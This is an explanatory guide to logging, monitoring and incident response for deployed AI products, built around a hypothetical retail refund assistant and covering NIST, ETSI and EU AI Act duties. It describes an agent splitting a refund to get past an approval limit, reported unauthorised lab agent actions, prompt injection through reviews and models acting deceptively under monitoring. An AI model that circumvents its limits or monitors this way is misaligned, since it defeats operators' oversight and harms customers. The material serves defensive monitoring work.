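# Monitoring, updating and incident disclosure for deployed AI products

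## What has to be done after an AI product is released

An AI product is a program or service whose output comes at least partly from a machine-learning model, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a system that sorts insurance claims. After release, it is exposed to users, data and attackers that the developer's tests did not include, and its operator keeps changing it. Someone therefore has to record and monitor what the product does, change it without making it worse, stop it when it fails, and tell authorities, affected organisations and users what happened.

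Software companies have monitored and updated their products and disclosed incidents for decades. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) traces the incident-response guides of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) back to 1991, and NIST now plans to adapt them to AI. When the old methods fall short, it is usually because of how companies build AI products and how models behave.

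### The parts of an AI product

Take a hypothetical retailer that runs an assistant for its customers, the example service. The assistant holds one million conversations a day, has access to account records and can issue refunds. The retailer did not train the underlying model; it pays another company, the model supplier, for the use of one. Because the assistant takes actions through tools over many steps, it is an agent as well as a chatbot. It has six parts:

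- The model, a trained network that turns incoming text into outgoing text. The supplier runs it.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the retailer places in front of every conversation, such as its refund policy.
- Retrieved data, which the product looks up during a conversation: order records, product pages, customer reviews.
- Tools, the functions that the model can call, such as "look up account" and "issue refund".
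- Safeguard classifiers, separate models that label inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or harmless, so that the product can block the harmful ones.
- Serving software, the ordinary code that joins the other parts, passes messages between them and fixes settings such as the length of a reply.

A change to any of these can change the whole product's behavior. Someone in marketing adds "always leave the customer satisfied" to the system prompt, and refunds go up. A new batch of customer reviews contains text that nobody at the retailer has read. The supplier replaces the model with a newer one, and a stricter classifier starts to block complaints about kitchen knives. The retailer's programmers changed no code in any of these cases, so a change log that covers only code would not include them.

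Agents have more parts that can go wrong than chatbots do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that each tool, external data source and memory store can introduce vulnerabilities. Unexpected behaviour in one component can also spread through later steps to the entire system, according to government agencies' guidance quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

### How it differs from ordinary software

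Ordinary software normally produces the same output when given the same input in the same state. A language model usually picks each piece of its text at random from a range of probable ones, so the same complaint can lead to a refund in one conversation and an apology in the next. This variation matters most after a failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop raised the difficulty of reproducing an AI incident once it is over. Records made at the time are often the only good evidence of what happened.

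No one can list in advance everything the product will do. A model's behaviour comes from patterns it learns from data, not from rules that engineers write one by one, and testing can only sample that behaviour. Suppose the assistant mishandles one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905), yet the fault would occur about 100 times a day in service.

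A bad line in the system prompt applies to every conversation from the moment the retailer saves it, whereas a shop clerk who misreads the refund policy misapplies it at only one desk. If the product handles a million conversations a day, spread evenly, a fault that lasts six hours can affect 250,000 of them. Any centrally hosted website has this weakness, but AI products are also exposed through their suppliers, because many companies build on the same model and a faulty change to it can reach all of their customers.

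The biggest difference from ordinary security work is that an agent can itself cause an incident, while security teams traditionally look for an intruder. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, which summarises NIST's report on the workshop, says that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unintended actions. Workshop participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

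The known cases come mostly from laboratories. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. All happened during training or evaluation, not in released products. Using the laboratories' reports and other documented instances, he puts the total at probably more than 80. He also finds that about half of the incidents reached an outside party, including Australia's Medicare portal. If an agent can get out of a test environment and into a stranger's systems, an operator that gives an agent real accounts and real money has to plan for the same behaviour.

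### The four operating duties

The common starting point for running such a product is NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidelines in November 2023 with 21 partner bodies, representing 18 countries in all. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The final chapter, on operation and maintenance, contains four duties, here as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), one of the partners, published them:

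1. Monitor the system's behaviour. Providers measure outputs and performance so that they can observe sudden and gradual changes that affect security. They should be able to identify intrusions, and also natural data drift, which is a slow shift in the data that the system meets.
2. Monitor the system's inputs. Within the limits of privacy law, providers log prompts and other requests so that they can audit, investigate and repair after a compromise or misuse. They may also add automatic detection of hostile or unusual inputs.
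3. Take a secure-by-design approach to updates. Updates install automatically by default. Providers test them on the understanding that a change to data, models or prompts can change behaviour, and they treat a major update like a new version. They also help customers to prepare, for example with preview access and with numbered versions of the interface.
4. Collect and share lessons. Providers join information-sharing communities, give security researchers consent to look for flaws and report them, publish bulletins where needed, and fix problems quickly.

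This list does not include stopping a failing product. The agencies cover incident plans, trained responders and offline backups in the chapter on deployment, which makes sense because a company needs these ready before release. A more serious gap is that the duties contain no quantities. They set no minimum period for keeping logs, no target for how fast a provider should notice a change, and no test for when an update counts as major. A company could read ten conversations a month and say that it monitors behaviour. The wording also focuses on changes "affecting security", which is better suited to detecting attackers than to detecting an agent that goes wrong on its own.

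### What has followed since 2023

Europe now has a formal standard on the subject, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from ETSI, one of its recognised standards bodies. The standard builds on the 2023 guidelines and a UK government Code of Practice, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its thirteen principles cover the same four phases as the guidelines and add a fifth, the end of a system's life, when the operator has to delete data and configuration details securely.

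CISA (2025) issued a playbook with voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish such sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments for learning, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event.

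Guidance on agents came later. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). It covers behaviour risks and accountability risks separately and has a chapter on operating agents securely. Its main instruction, which the software vendor TinyFish quotes, is to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The retailer, for example, might hold each refund for an hour so that staff can cancel a bad batch.

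How to monitor a released AI product is much less settled than the duty to do so. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI systems are nascent.

### Vulnerability, incident, control incident, near-miss

People use "incident" for almost anything that goes wrong with an AI product. Operators need more precise terms, because the right response and the duty to report vary from case to case.

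A *vulnerability* is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant's refund tool accepts another customer's order number. If the retailer checks the logs and finds that nobody has used the flaw, it has a vulnerability to repair but no incident yet.

A *cybersecurity incident* is any event that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, the systems it enables, or the information stored on any of them. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives this as NIST's working definition, which comes from CISA's playbook. For instance, an attacker posts a product review with instructions hidden in it, a technique called prompt injection. An AI assistant retrieves the review while helping a shopper, follows the instructions and sends the shopper's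 address to the attacker.

In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating agents, which use the term *control incident*. (The full term is "SI control incident", because US agencies now write "super intelligence" for AI.) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term means that one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in oversight. This can happen without an attacker. For example, suppose the retailer requires staff approval for any refund above $100. A customer complains about a $400 order, and the assistant issues five refunds of $80, though nobody told it to get around the limit.

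A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. In the same story, it would be a near-miss if the assistant submitted the five refunds together and the payment system, which allows only one refund per order, rejected the batch before any money moved.

The word "uninstructed" excludes actions directed by an adversary as well as those directed by the operator. If hidden text in a review had told the assistant to split the refund, the event would be a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. The Mitiga executive in TechRadar objects that this leaves out hijacked agents, although their victims suffer just the same. He has a point about containment, because the retailer should switch off the refund tool in either case and will seldom know at the start which case it has. But the repair depends on the cause. After an injection,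 the retailer needs better screening of retrieved text, whereas if the agent split refunds on its own, the retailer needs a different model, prompt or set of permissions. Only the trace, the ordered record of the session's inputs, outputs, tool calls and safeguard decisions, can show which it was.

The definitions are also inconsistent about events that nearly happened. Imminent danger is enough to count as a cybersecurity incident, but an agent only coming close to breaching its limits counts as a near-miss. A company that counts both on one chart will have to decide how to treat such events.

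Some harm falls under none of these terms. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, nobody has broken in and the agent has not overstepped its permissions. Raunak and Cihon classify such cases as "AI-induced incidents", in which the development, use or malfunction of a system causes harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on them but has set no date.

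### Who owes what, and why

A provider develops an AI model or system and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses someone else's AI system in its own work or service. The model supplier is the provider of the model. The retailer is the provider of the assistant, which it built and which carries its name, but it is in a deployer's position towards the supplier because it depends on a model it cannot inspect. A second shop chain that licensed the finished assistant would be only a deployer, at least until it altered the product. ETSI notes that operators who change a system can become providers under the EU's AI Act.

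NCSC and CISA place more responsibility on the provider of an AI component than on its users. Users, including companies that build on the component, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks, so the provider should take responsibility for the users' security. Where the provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell the companies that build on the component and advise them on safe use.

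ETSI's standard divides the work in more detail, between "Developers" and "System Operators". In the table, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Task | Developer (the model supplier) | System Operator (the retailer) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Should keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and configuration | Shall log system and user actions; should analyse the logs |
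| Performance over time | Should monitor it | Should monitor it |
| Updates | Shall provide security updates where possible and notify operators | Shall deliver security updates to users; shall tell users before a model update |
| Readiness for incidents | Shall write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Shall do the same; should be able to restore a known good state |
| Flaw reports from outsiders | Shall publish a disclosure policy | Shall publish a disclosure policy |
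| Help during an incident | Should support users and others affected | Should support users and others affected |

The retailer adapts a system and writes its own system prompt, so it also counts as a Developer and takes on duties from both columns. In the first row, keeping logs is a requirement but analysing them is only a recommendation, so an operator could meet the requirement without anyone reading the logs.

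How binding these duties are depends on their source. Law is the strongest. The EU's AI Act and several US state laws require certain companies to report certain events by fixed deadlines. A contract binds only the companies that signed it, but it can require more than the law does. Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment it has published, such as a promise on its website to answer every flaw report within five days, even though they signed nothing. Voluntary guidance, including the 2023 guidelines and the US practices of October 2026, carries no penalty of its own.

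Guidance can still become binding. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, though this is a forecast, not a court ruling. Contracts are a more certain way to make guidance binding. ETSI recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow its standard, and a retailer that writes the standard into its supply contract can enforce each "shall" as a contract term.

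For the example service, the contract with the model supplier may matter more day to day than any statute. When refunds go wrong, the retailer has its own prompts and payment records, but only the supplier knows whether it recently changed the model. Unless the contract requires the supplier to report incidents, the retailer may first learn of a supplier's fault from its own customers. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop saw this problem across the industry, because model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control both the technical records and the means of repair. The participants wanted contracts to include incident notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to supply evidence.

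## Keeping records of what the system does

A good trace lets someone who never saw a session reconstruct it step by step. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines observability as how far an operator can monitor a system's basis for decisions, internal state and data flow. The institute says that operators who can stop a system but cannot observe it tend to take excessive countermeasures. For example, a retailer that cannot tell which refunds were wrong may have to stop all refunds. The institute also notes that staff often cannot tell at first that an incident involves AI, because it looks like an ordinary security problem. Nobody knows in advance which sessions will matter, so the retailer has to record all of them as they happen.

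### What a trace contains

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Session number and time of each step | Which entries belong together, and in what order? |
| Account | Who was affected, and whose permissions did the assistant use? |
| Model version and settings | Had the supplier changed the model? |
| System prompt version | Which standing instructions applied? |
| Input | What did the customer ask for? |
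| Retrieved documents | What else did the model read, and did it include hidden instructions? |
| Output | What did the customer read? |
| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the assistant do, and what came back? |
| Safeguard decisions | What did the classifiers check, and what did they conclude? |
| Refused actions | What did the assistant attempt without success? |

Some of these fields are easy to record badly. If the retailer requests a model by a name such as "latest", the supplier may serve a different model next month, so the trace needs the exact version that responded. A retrieved web page may also change, so a link to it is not enough. The retailer can store each version of the page once and have the traces point to that copy.

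Take the $400 order that the assistant refunded in five parts, each below the $100 approval limit. The payment records contain five refunds of $80, which could be for five separate items. Suppose the trace contains this:

1. At 14:02:10 the customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the money back.
2. The product retrieves the order record and three customer reviews.
3. At 14:02:14 the assistant calls the refund tool for $400. The tool refuses, because staff have not approved the amount.
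4. Between 14:02:16 and 14:02:21 the assistant makes five calls for $80 each, and all succeed.
5. The assistant tells the customer that the full refund is on its way. The classifier has labelled the customer's message and the reply as harmless, but it never checked the tool calls.

The reviews contain no instructions and the customer did not ask for the refund to be split, so an attack is unlikely. The refused call is the most important entry because it shows that the assistant issued the $80 refunds right after it hit the limit. On this evidence, the event is a control incident. The version field also shows a possible cause, a new system prompt that marketing had saved that morning with the line "always leave the customer satisfied". Staff can search for other sessions in which smaller refunds follow a refused one, and compare how often this happened before and after the change. They can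 also replay the session, though a single run proves little.

The trace does not show why the model split the refund. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and the retailer should keep that text if the supplier provides it, although it can only suggest the reason and not prove it. Rao and colleagues quote research that found "promising early signs" in monitoring such reasoning but called for more work on how to do it.

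### Protecting the log

An attacker who breaks in has a reason to alter the log, and so may an employee who made a mistake. An agent with broad permissions could also damage it, on purpose or by accident. Four measures protect it:

- Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions until a set date.
- Separate credentials guard the log store, so that a stolen password for the product does not open the log as well.
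- The agent has no write access. The serving software, through which every tool call passes, makes the entries. If the agent kept its own log, it could leave things out.
- Hashes reveal alteration. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if anyone changes a single character.

Operators usually link the hashes in a chain. The hash of entry *n* is hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ), where H is the hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and rₙ is the new entry. If someone edits entry 500, the hashes from 500 onwards no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the operator copies the latest hash every few minutes to a system that requires different credentials.

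A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged, but the retailer can find such gaps by comparing the log with an independent record. Every refund in the payment system should match a tool call in a trace. A refund without a match means that the logging failed or that someone issued the refund without using the assistant.

### The conflict with privacy

Customers tell chatbots personal details that aren't needed to process a refund, such as an illness or a divorce. Data protection law in Europe and elsewhere includes a principle of data minimisation, which limits a company to keeping only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Many laws also let people demand that their data be deleted, with exceptions. Replacing names with numbers only partly protects users' identities. Rao and colleagues cite research on agents which found that timestamps and activity details can still help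 an outsider identify a user.

The retailer can also honor deletion requests without removing entries from an append-only log. It encrypts each customer's text with a separate key and builds the hash chain over the encrypted text. When a customer asks for deletion, the retailer destroys that customer's key. Nobody can then read the text, even in backups, but the chain stays intact.

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the model supplier stores neither their prompts nor the answers. If the retailer signs one, its own trace is the only full record, and the supplier cannot later look up what its model received.

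### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also override a company's promise to delete users' data. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, denied a request for "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could segregate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say that it had done so or would. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order expressly included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein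 left the order in place on 26 June.

The order covered only some of OpenAI's products. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) lists ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team as covered, along with companies that use OpenAI's models through the programming interface (API). The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not cover API customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no data of theirs to preserve. Before the order, OpenAI normally removed deleted chats and API logs from the covered products within 30 days. It moved the preserved data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access.

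OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) put the parties' agreement to end it into effect on 9 October. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It must also continue preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the requests come from.

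The publishers could still obtain the remaining logs after the order ended. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of chats in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), and on 5 January 2026 the court upheld orders to hand over a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). OpenAI called the allegations false. In August it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

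Other operators should build a hold function before they need one. It should suspend deletion for chosen accounts, dates or regions and move that data to restricted storage. Without it, a company ordered to preserve data may have to stop all deletion. The privacy notice should also say, as OpenAI's retention policy does, that legal duties can delay deletion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets a minimum retention period only for high-risk systems. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya's copy) sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control and apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part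 of the records that financial law requires.

These duties do not apply yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks up the changes. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys.

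A refund assistant would normally be in neither group, so the Act sets no minimum period for the retailer to keep its logs. If the retailer also used a model to rank job applicants, it would have to keep that model's logs for at least six months from December 2027. If the supplier deleted its API logs after 30 days, the retailer would need to keep its own.

The Act is less exact about what to record. *Article 12*, in the Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help monitor operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those fields are the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other providers have to decide whether, for instance,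 a prompt version belongs in the log.

### Ways to keep less

The reason to keep less data is privacy, since storage is rarely an obstacle. If each of the example service's conversations takes up 20 kilobytes, a day's traces total 20 gigabytes and six months' traces total less than 4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

A common compromise is to keep every full trace for a short time, such as 30 days, and flagged sessions for much longer. If safeguards flag one session in 1,000, the retailer keeps 1,000 a day long-term instead of a million. But the long-term records then cover only problems that somebody thought to look for. The split refund might not have been flagged, because the classifier detected nothing harmful. The retailer could also keep every session in which money moved or a tool refused an action, plus a random 1 per cent of the rest. If a fault occurs 100 times a day,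 the random sample would catch about one case a day.

Redaction removes names, addresses and card numbers before storage. It works best on data with a fixed format and worst on stories. An analysis of real chats, cited by Rao and colleagues, found that automatic detectors of personal information mostly missed the sensitive details in sexually explicit storytelling. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software blanks out every order number, nobody can see that the assistant opened another customer's order. Giving each order number its own code and using that code wherever the number appears avoids this, though anyone who holds the key to the codes can recover the original numbers.

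Aggregate analysis lets staff study patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, is a documented method:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of features such as its topic, under instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar ones lie close together, and groups them into clusters.
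3. A model gives each cluster a title and a description, again without private details. The system drops clusters that contain too few conversations or users.
4. A model checks the descriptions for remaining private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones, which staff can browse.

At the retailer, staff might see that "refunds for broken kitchen appliances" has doubled since Monday. They could not use the clusters to reconstruct the coffee-machine session, and the minimum cluster size hides rare events, which are often the ones that matter in security. Tamkin and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also say, as Rao and colleagues report, that Clio cannot definitively determine what users intended and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems. Clio needs the original conversations as input,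 so it can allow a company to delete them sooner but cannot replace them.

### How record-keeping fails

Omitting version labels from traces is a small mistake that can make problems much harder to diagnose. If the retailer changed its prompt on Tuesday and the supplier changed the model on Wednesday, staff could not tell from unlabelled traces which change caused a problem, particularly if each change reached different customers at different hours. They would have to guess from the dates, and might undo the harmless change.

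Logs are also split between teams. Customer support has the chats, finance has the refunds, marketing has the old prompts, and the supplier knows the model version. Participants in NIST's workshops said that logging across distributed infrastructure is difficult, and Rao and colleagues add that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. Clocks on different machines also differ slightly, which can make a refund appear to come before the request that caused it. Attaching the session number and the number of the triggering step to every entry in every system solves this, because investigators can then follow the order of events without relying on the clocks.

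The third failure is to delete logs before anyone notices the problem. Suppose a fault causes 100 bad refunds a day and an auditor finds it after 90 days. If the retailer keeps traces for only 30 days, it has lost the ones that would explain 6,000 of the 9,000 refunds. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran large searches of old logs in 2026, which a short retention period would have made impossible. The retailer should keep logs for as long as it is likely to take to discover a fault by the slowest route, such as a quarterly audit, plus time to investigate. It should also suspend deletion at the first sign of trouble and ask the supplier to do the same that day, because the supplier's copy may be deleted within a few days.

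## Monitoring for misuse, intrusion and unintended behaviour

The example service produces a million traces a day. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 50,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 6,250 people. Software therefore has to pick out the few that staff should see. It looks for customers who misuse the assistant, outsiders who break in or hijack it, and actions by the assistant that nobody asked for.

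### What NIST found

Rao and colleagues sorted the monitoring of released AI systems into six categories, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The table gives the question behind each category and the main difficulties practitioners and researchers described.

| Category | Question | Main gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few agreed baselines; too little data on what a correct answer would be |
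| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered across machines; indirect costs, such as staff time |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Little knowledge of who the users are, what they intend and how the system changes their behaviour |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Models that behave deceptively when someone monitors them |
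| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations; complicated, changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Few measures of benefit; harm spread thinly over many people; no view of what others do with openly released models |

The categories overlap. When the assistant split a $400 refund into five parts, it stopped working as intended, broke company policy and got past a security limit. If the retailer gives each category to a different department, each may assume that another is handling the incident.

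Some gaps affect every category. Practitioners lack trusted standards for methods and tools, and many are unsure what to measure. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. A retailer, for example, might count swear words and slow replies for months without checking the refunds. One workshop participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked who should do the monitoring and how often. The report collects opinions and does not test any method, so it is more useful for finding gaps in a monitoring plan than for writing one. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026.

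### The layers

Operators usually run several monitors together, because attackers and misbehaving agents can evade any single one.

The cheapest layer monitors account activity and needs no AI. The retailer counts refunds per week and messages per minute, and checks for accounts that share a payment card or delivery address. Forty refund requests in one night from new accounts with the same address are probably fraud. Because this layer can work without reading conversations, it intrudes least on privacy. It will miss a single harmful conversation by an otherwise ordinary customer.

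Classifiers check inputs and outputs one message at a time. They can block a reply before anyone reads it, but they have to be fast because the customer is waiting. They should also check retrieved text, such as product reviews, because it can contain hidden instructions. A classifier that checks replies without the questions will get some of them wrong. For example, "Two spoonfuls should be enough" is harmless in reply to a question about coffee but dangerous in reply to one about poison.

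Rules on tool calls are ordinary code that sits between the model and the tool. The retailer's $100 approval limit is one, and another might refuse any request for an account other than the customer's own. Such rules give the same result every time, which makes them the most dependable layer for the cases they cover, but somebody has to anticipate those cases. In the coffee-machine session, the rule limited each refund but not the total refunded per order.

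A second model can review the whole trace. The retailer gives it the session and the refund policy and asks, for instance, whether the assistant got around a refusal. Each of the five $80 refunds was within the limit, so only a review of the sequence would have caught the problem. Reviewing whole traces takes more compute than checking single messages and often happens afterwards. Holding refunds for an hour gives the review that long to finish before the retailer pays them.

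Human reviewers, whose time is the scarcest resource in the system, make the decisions where an error would have serious consequences. They also label difficult cases, and engineers use those labels to correct the automatic layers.

AI providers arrange their automatic checks by speed, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Filters and classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers analyse whatever the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically search logs for failures that the real-time checks missed.

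Automated monitoring still leaves many incidents for people to find. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered production incidents in general, so the share for misuse may differ. A "report a problem" button that leads to a person who can act is part of the monitoring system, and probably one of its cheaper parts.

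### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 100 of the example service's million daily conversations are harmful. A first classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000. Despite this low false-positive rate, only 1.8 per cent of the roughly 5,090 alerts that staff receive are correct.

In general, if a share *p* of conversations is harmful, and the classifier catches a share *r* of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are correct is

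*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is as small as 0.0001, the share of alerts that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. For half of the alerts to be correct, this classifier could wrongly flag only about 0.009 per cent of harmless conversations, which is 55 times lower than its current rate.

Few classifiers are that precise, so operators add a second stage that checks only what the first one flagged. Suppose the second stage keeps 90 per cent of the true alerts and removes 98 per cent of the false ones.

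| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful | Review time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50,000 hours |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 90 | about 5,000 | about 5,090 | 1.8% | about 255 hours |
| Kept by the second stage | 81 | about 100 | about 181 | 45% | about 9 hours |

The number of people needed for the daily work falls from 32 to slightly more than one, but the retailer misses 19 harmful conversations a day instead of 10.

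The calculation assumes that every alert takes three minutes to review, that no conversation causes two alerts, that reviewers are always right and that error rates stay the same from day to day. The assumption most likely to fail is that the second stage removes 98 per cent of the false alerts that reach it. The first classifier has already misclassified these conversations, and a second one trained on similar examples will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second stage removed only 80 per cent, about 1,000 false alerts would remain, 7.5 per cent of alerts would be correct and the review would take 54 hours.

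In practice, the retailer does not know that there are 100 harmful conversations to find. Random checks won't show how many the monitors miss, because a sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations has only about a 2 per cent chance of containing even one of the 19. A better way is to run known harmful test conversations through the monitors and count how many go unflagged. Staff can also check whether any monitor had flagged each case that came to light another way, such as through a complaint or a payment audit.

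### Two-stage classifiers in practice

Two laboratories published designs of this type in January 2026. Both use a probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's internal activity as input. Since the main model has already computed this activity, running a probe on every conversation takes very little extra computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, compares four systems for blocking jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce what its developer has forbidden:

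- separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, the previous generation;
- a single classifier that judges each reply together with the conversation it belongs to;
- a two-stage version of that classifier;
- the production system, in which a probe screens everything and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier re-examines what it flags.

Human testers attacked the systems, and the researchers counted the serious weaknesses found per thousand attack queries, since some systems faced more queries than others. They included only testers who had more than 5 per cent of their queries refused, which presumably leaves out people who hardly tried. The production system was the most robust and used the least computation, and the researchers considered its refusal rates acceptable.

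The researchers measured those refusal rates on real traffic in the first week after release, which is a harder test than a prepared set of questions. Because harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate. It doesn't measure misses, and the only evidence about those comes from the testers' attacks. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a design with two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score clearly low or clearly high, and those in between go to a better classifier that needs more compute. Engineers can widen the middle band to send more cases to that classifier, but this increases the total compute used.

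The same paper sets separate targets for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, false alarms on ordinary long conversations, and missed attacks that unfold over several turns. This is good practice because a single accuracy figure can be meaningless. A classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would correctly classify about 99.99 per cent of the example service's traffic.

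### Setting a threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which something happens. Suppose the score is a reliable probability *q* that a conversation is harmful. Acting on a harmless conversation costs *F*, and ignoring a harmful one costs *M*. The operator should act when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher:

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*F*, or *q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

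If a reviewer costs the retailer $50 an hour, three wasted minutes cost $2.50. If a missed case of refund fraud costs $100, staff should review any conversation that is more than 2.4 per cent likely to be fraud. On average, the first classifier's alerts are 1.8 per cent likely to be fraud, so reviewing all of them would lose money. Each day, it would prevent $9,000 of fraud but waste $12,500 of staff time. With the second stage, reviewers prevent $8,100 of fraud a day and waste $250 of staff time.

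The result reverses for more serious harm. Each day, the second stage saves about $12,250 of staff time but discards nine true cases, so it is worth using only if a missed case costs less than about $1,360. If the assistant were sending customers' home addresses to strangers, the retailer should pay for the extra reviewers or buy a better second stage.

*F* also depends on what the operator does after an alert. A needless review wastes only three minutes of a reviewer's time, but a wrongful ban may lose the operator a customer, and a wrongful call to the police can seriously harm an innocent person. Each response therefore needs its own threshold.

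Sidhu and colleagues propose that operators write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and recalibrate at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after every model update or change to the safety filters. They also propose a target for the average time between the start of an incident and its detection. The retailer's target for bad refunds could be under an hour, when it can still cancel the payment. Their proposal lets software merge duplicate alerts to spare reviewers, but never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly.

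### What follows an alert

An operator has five main responses, from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

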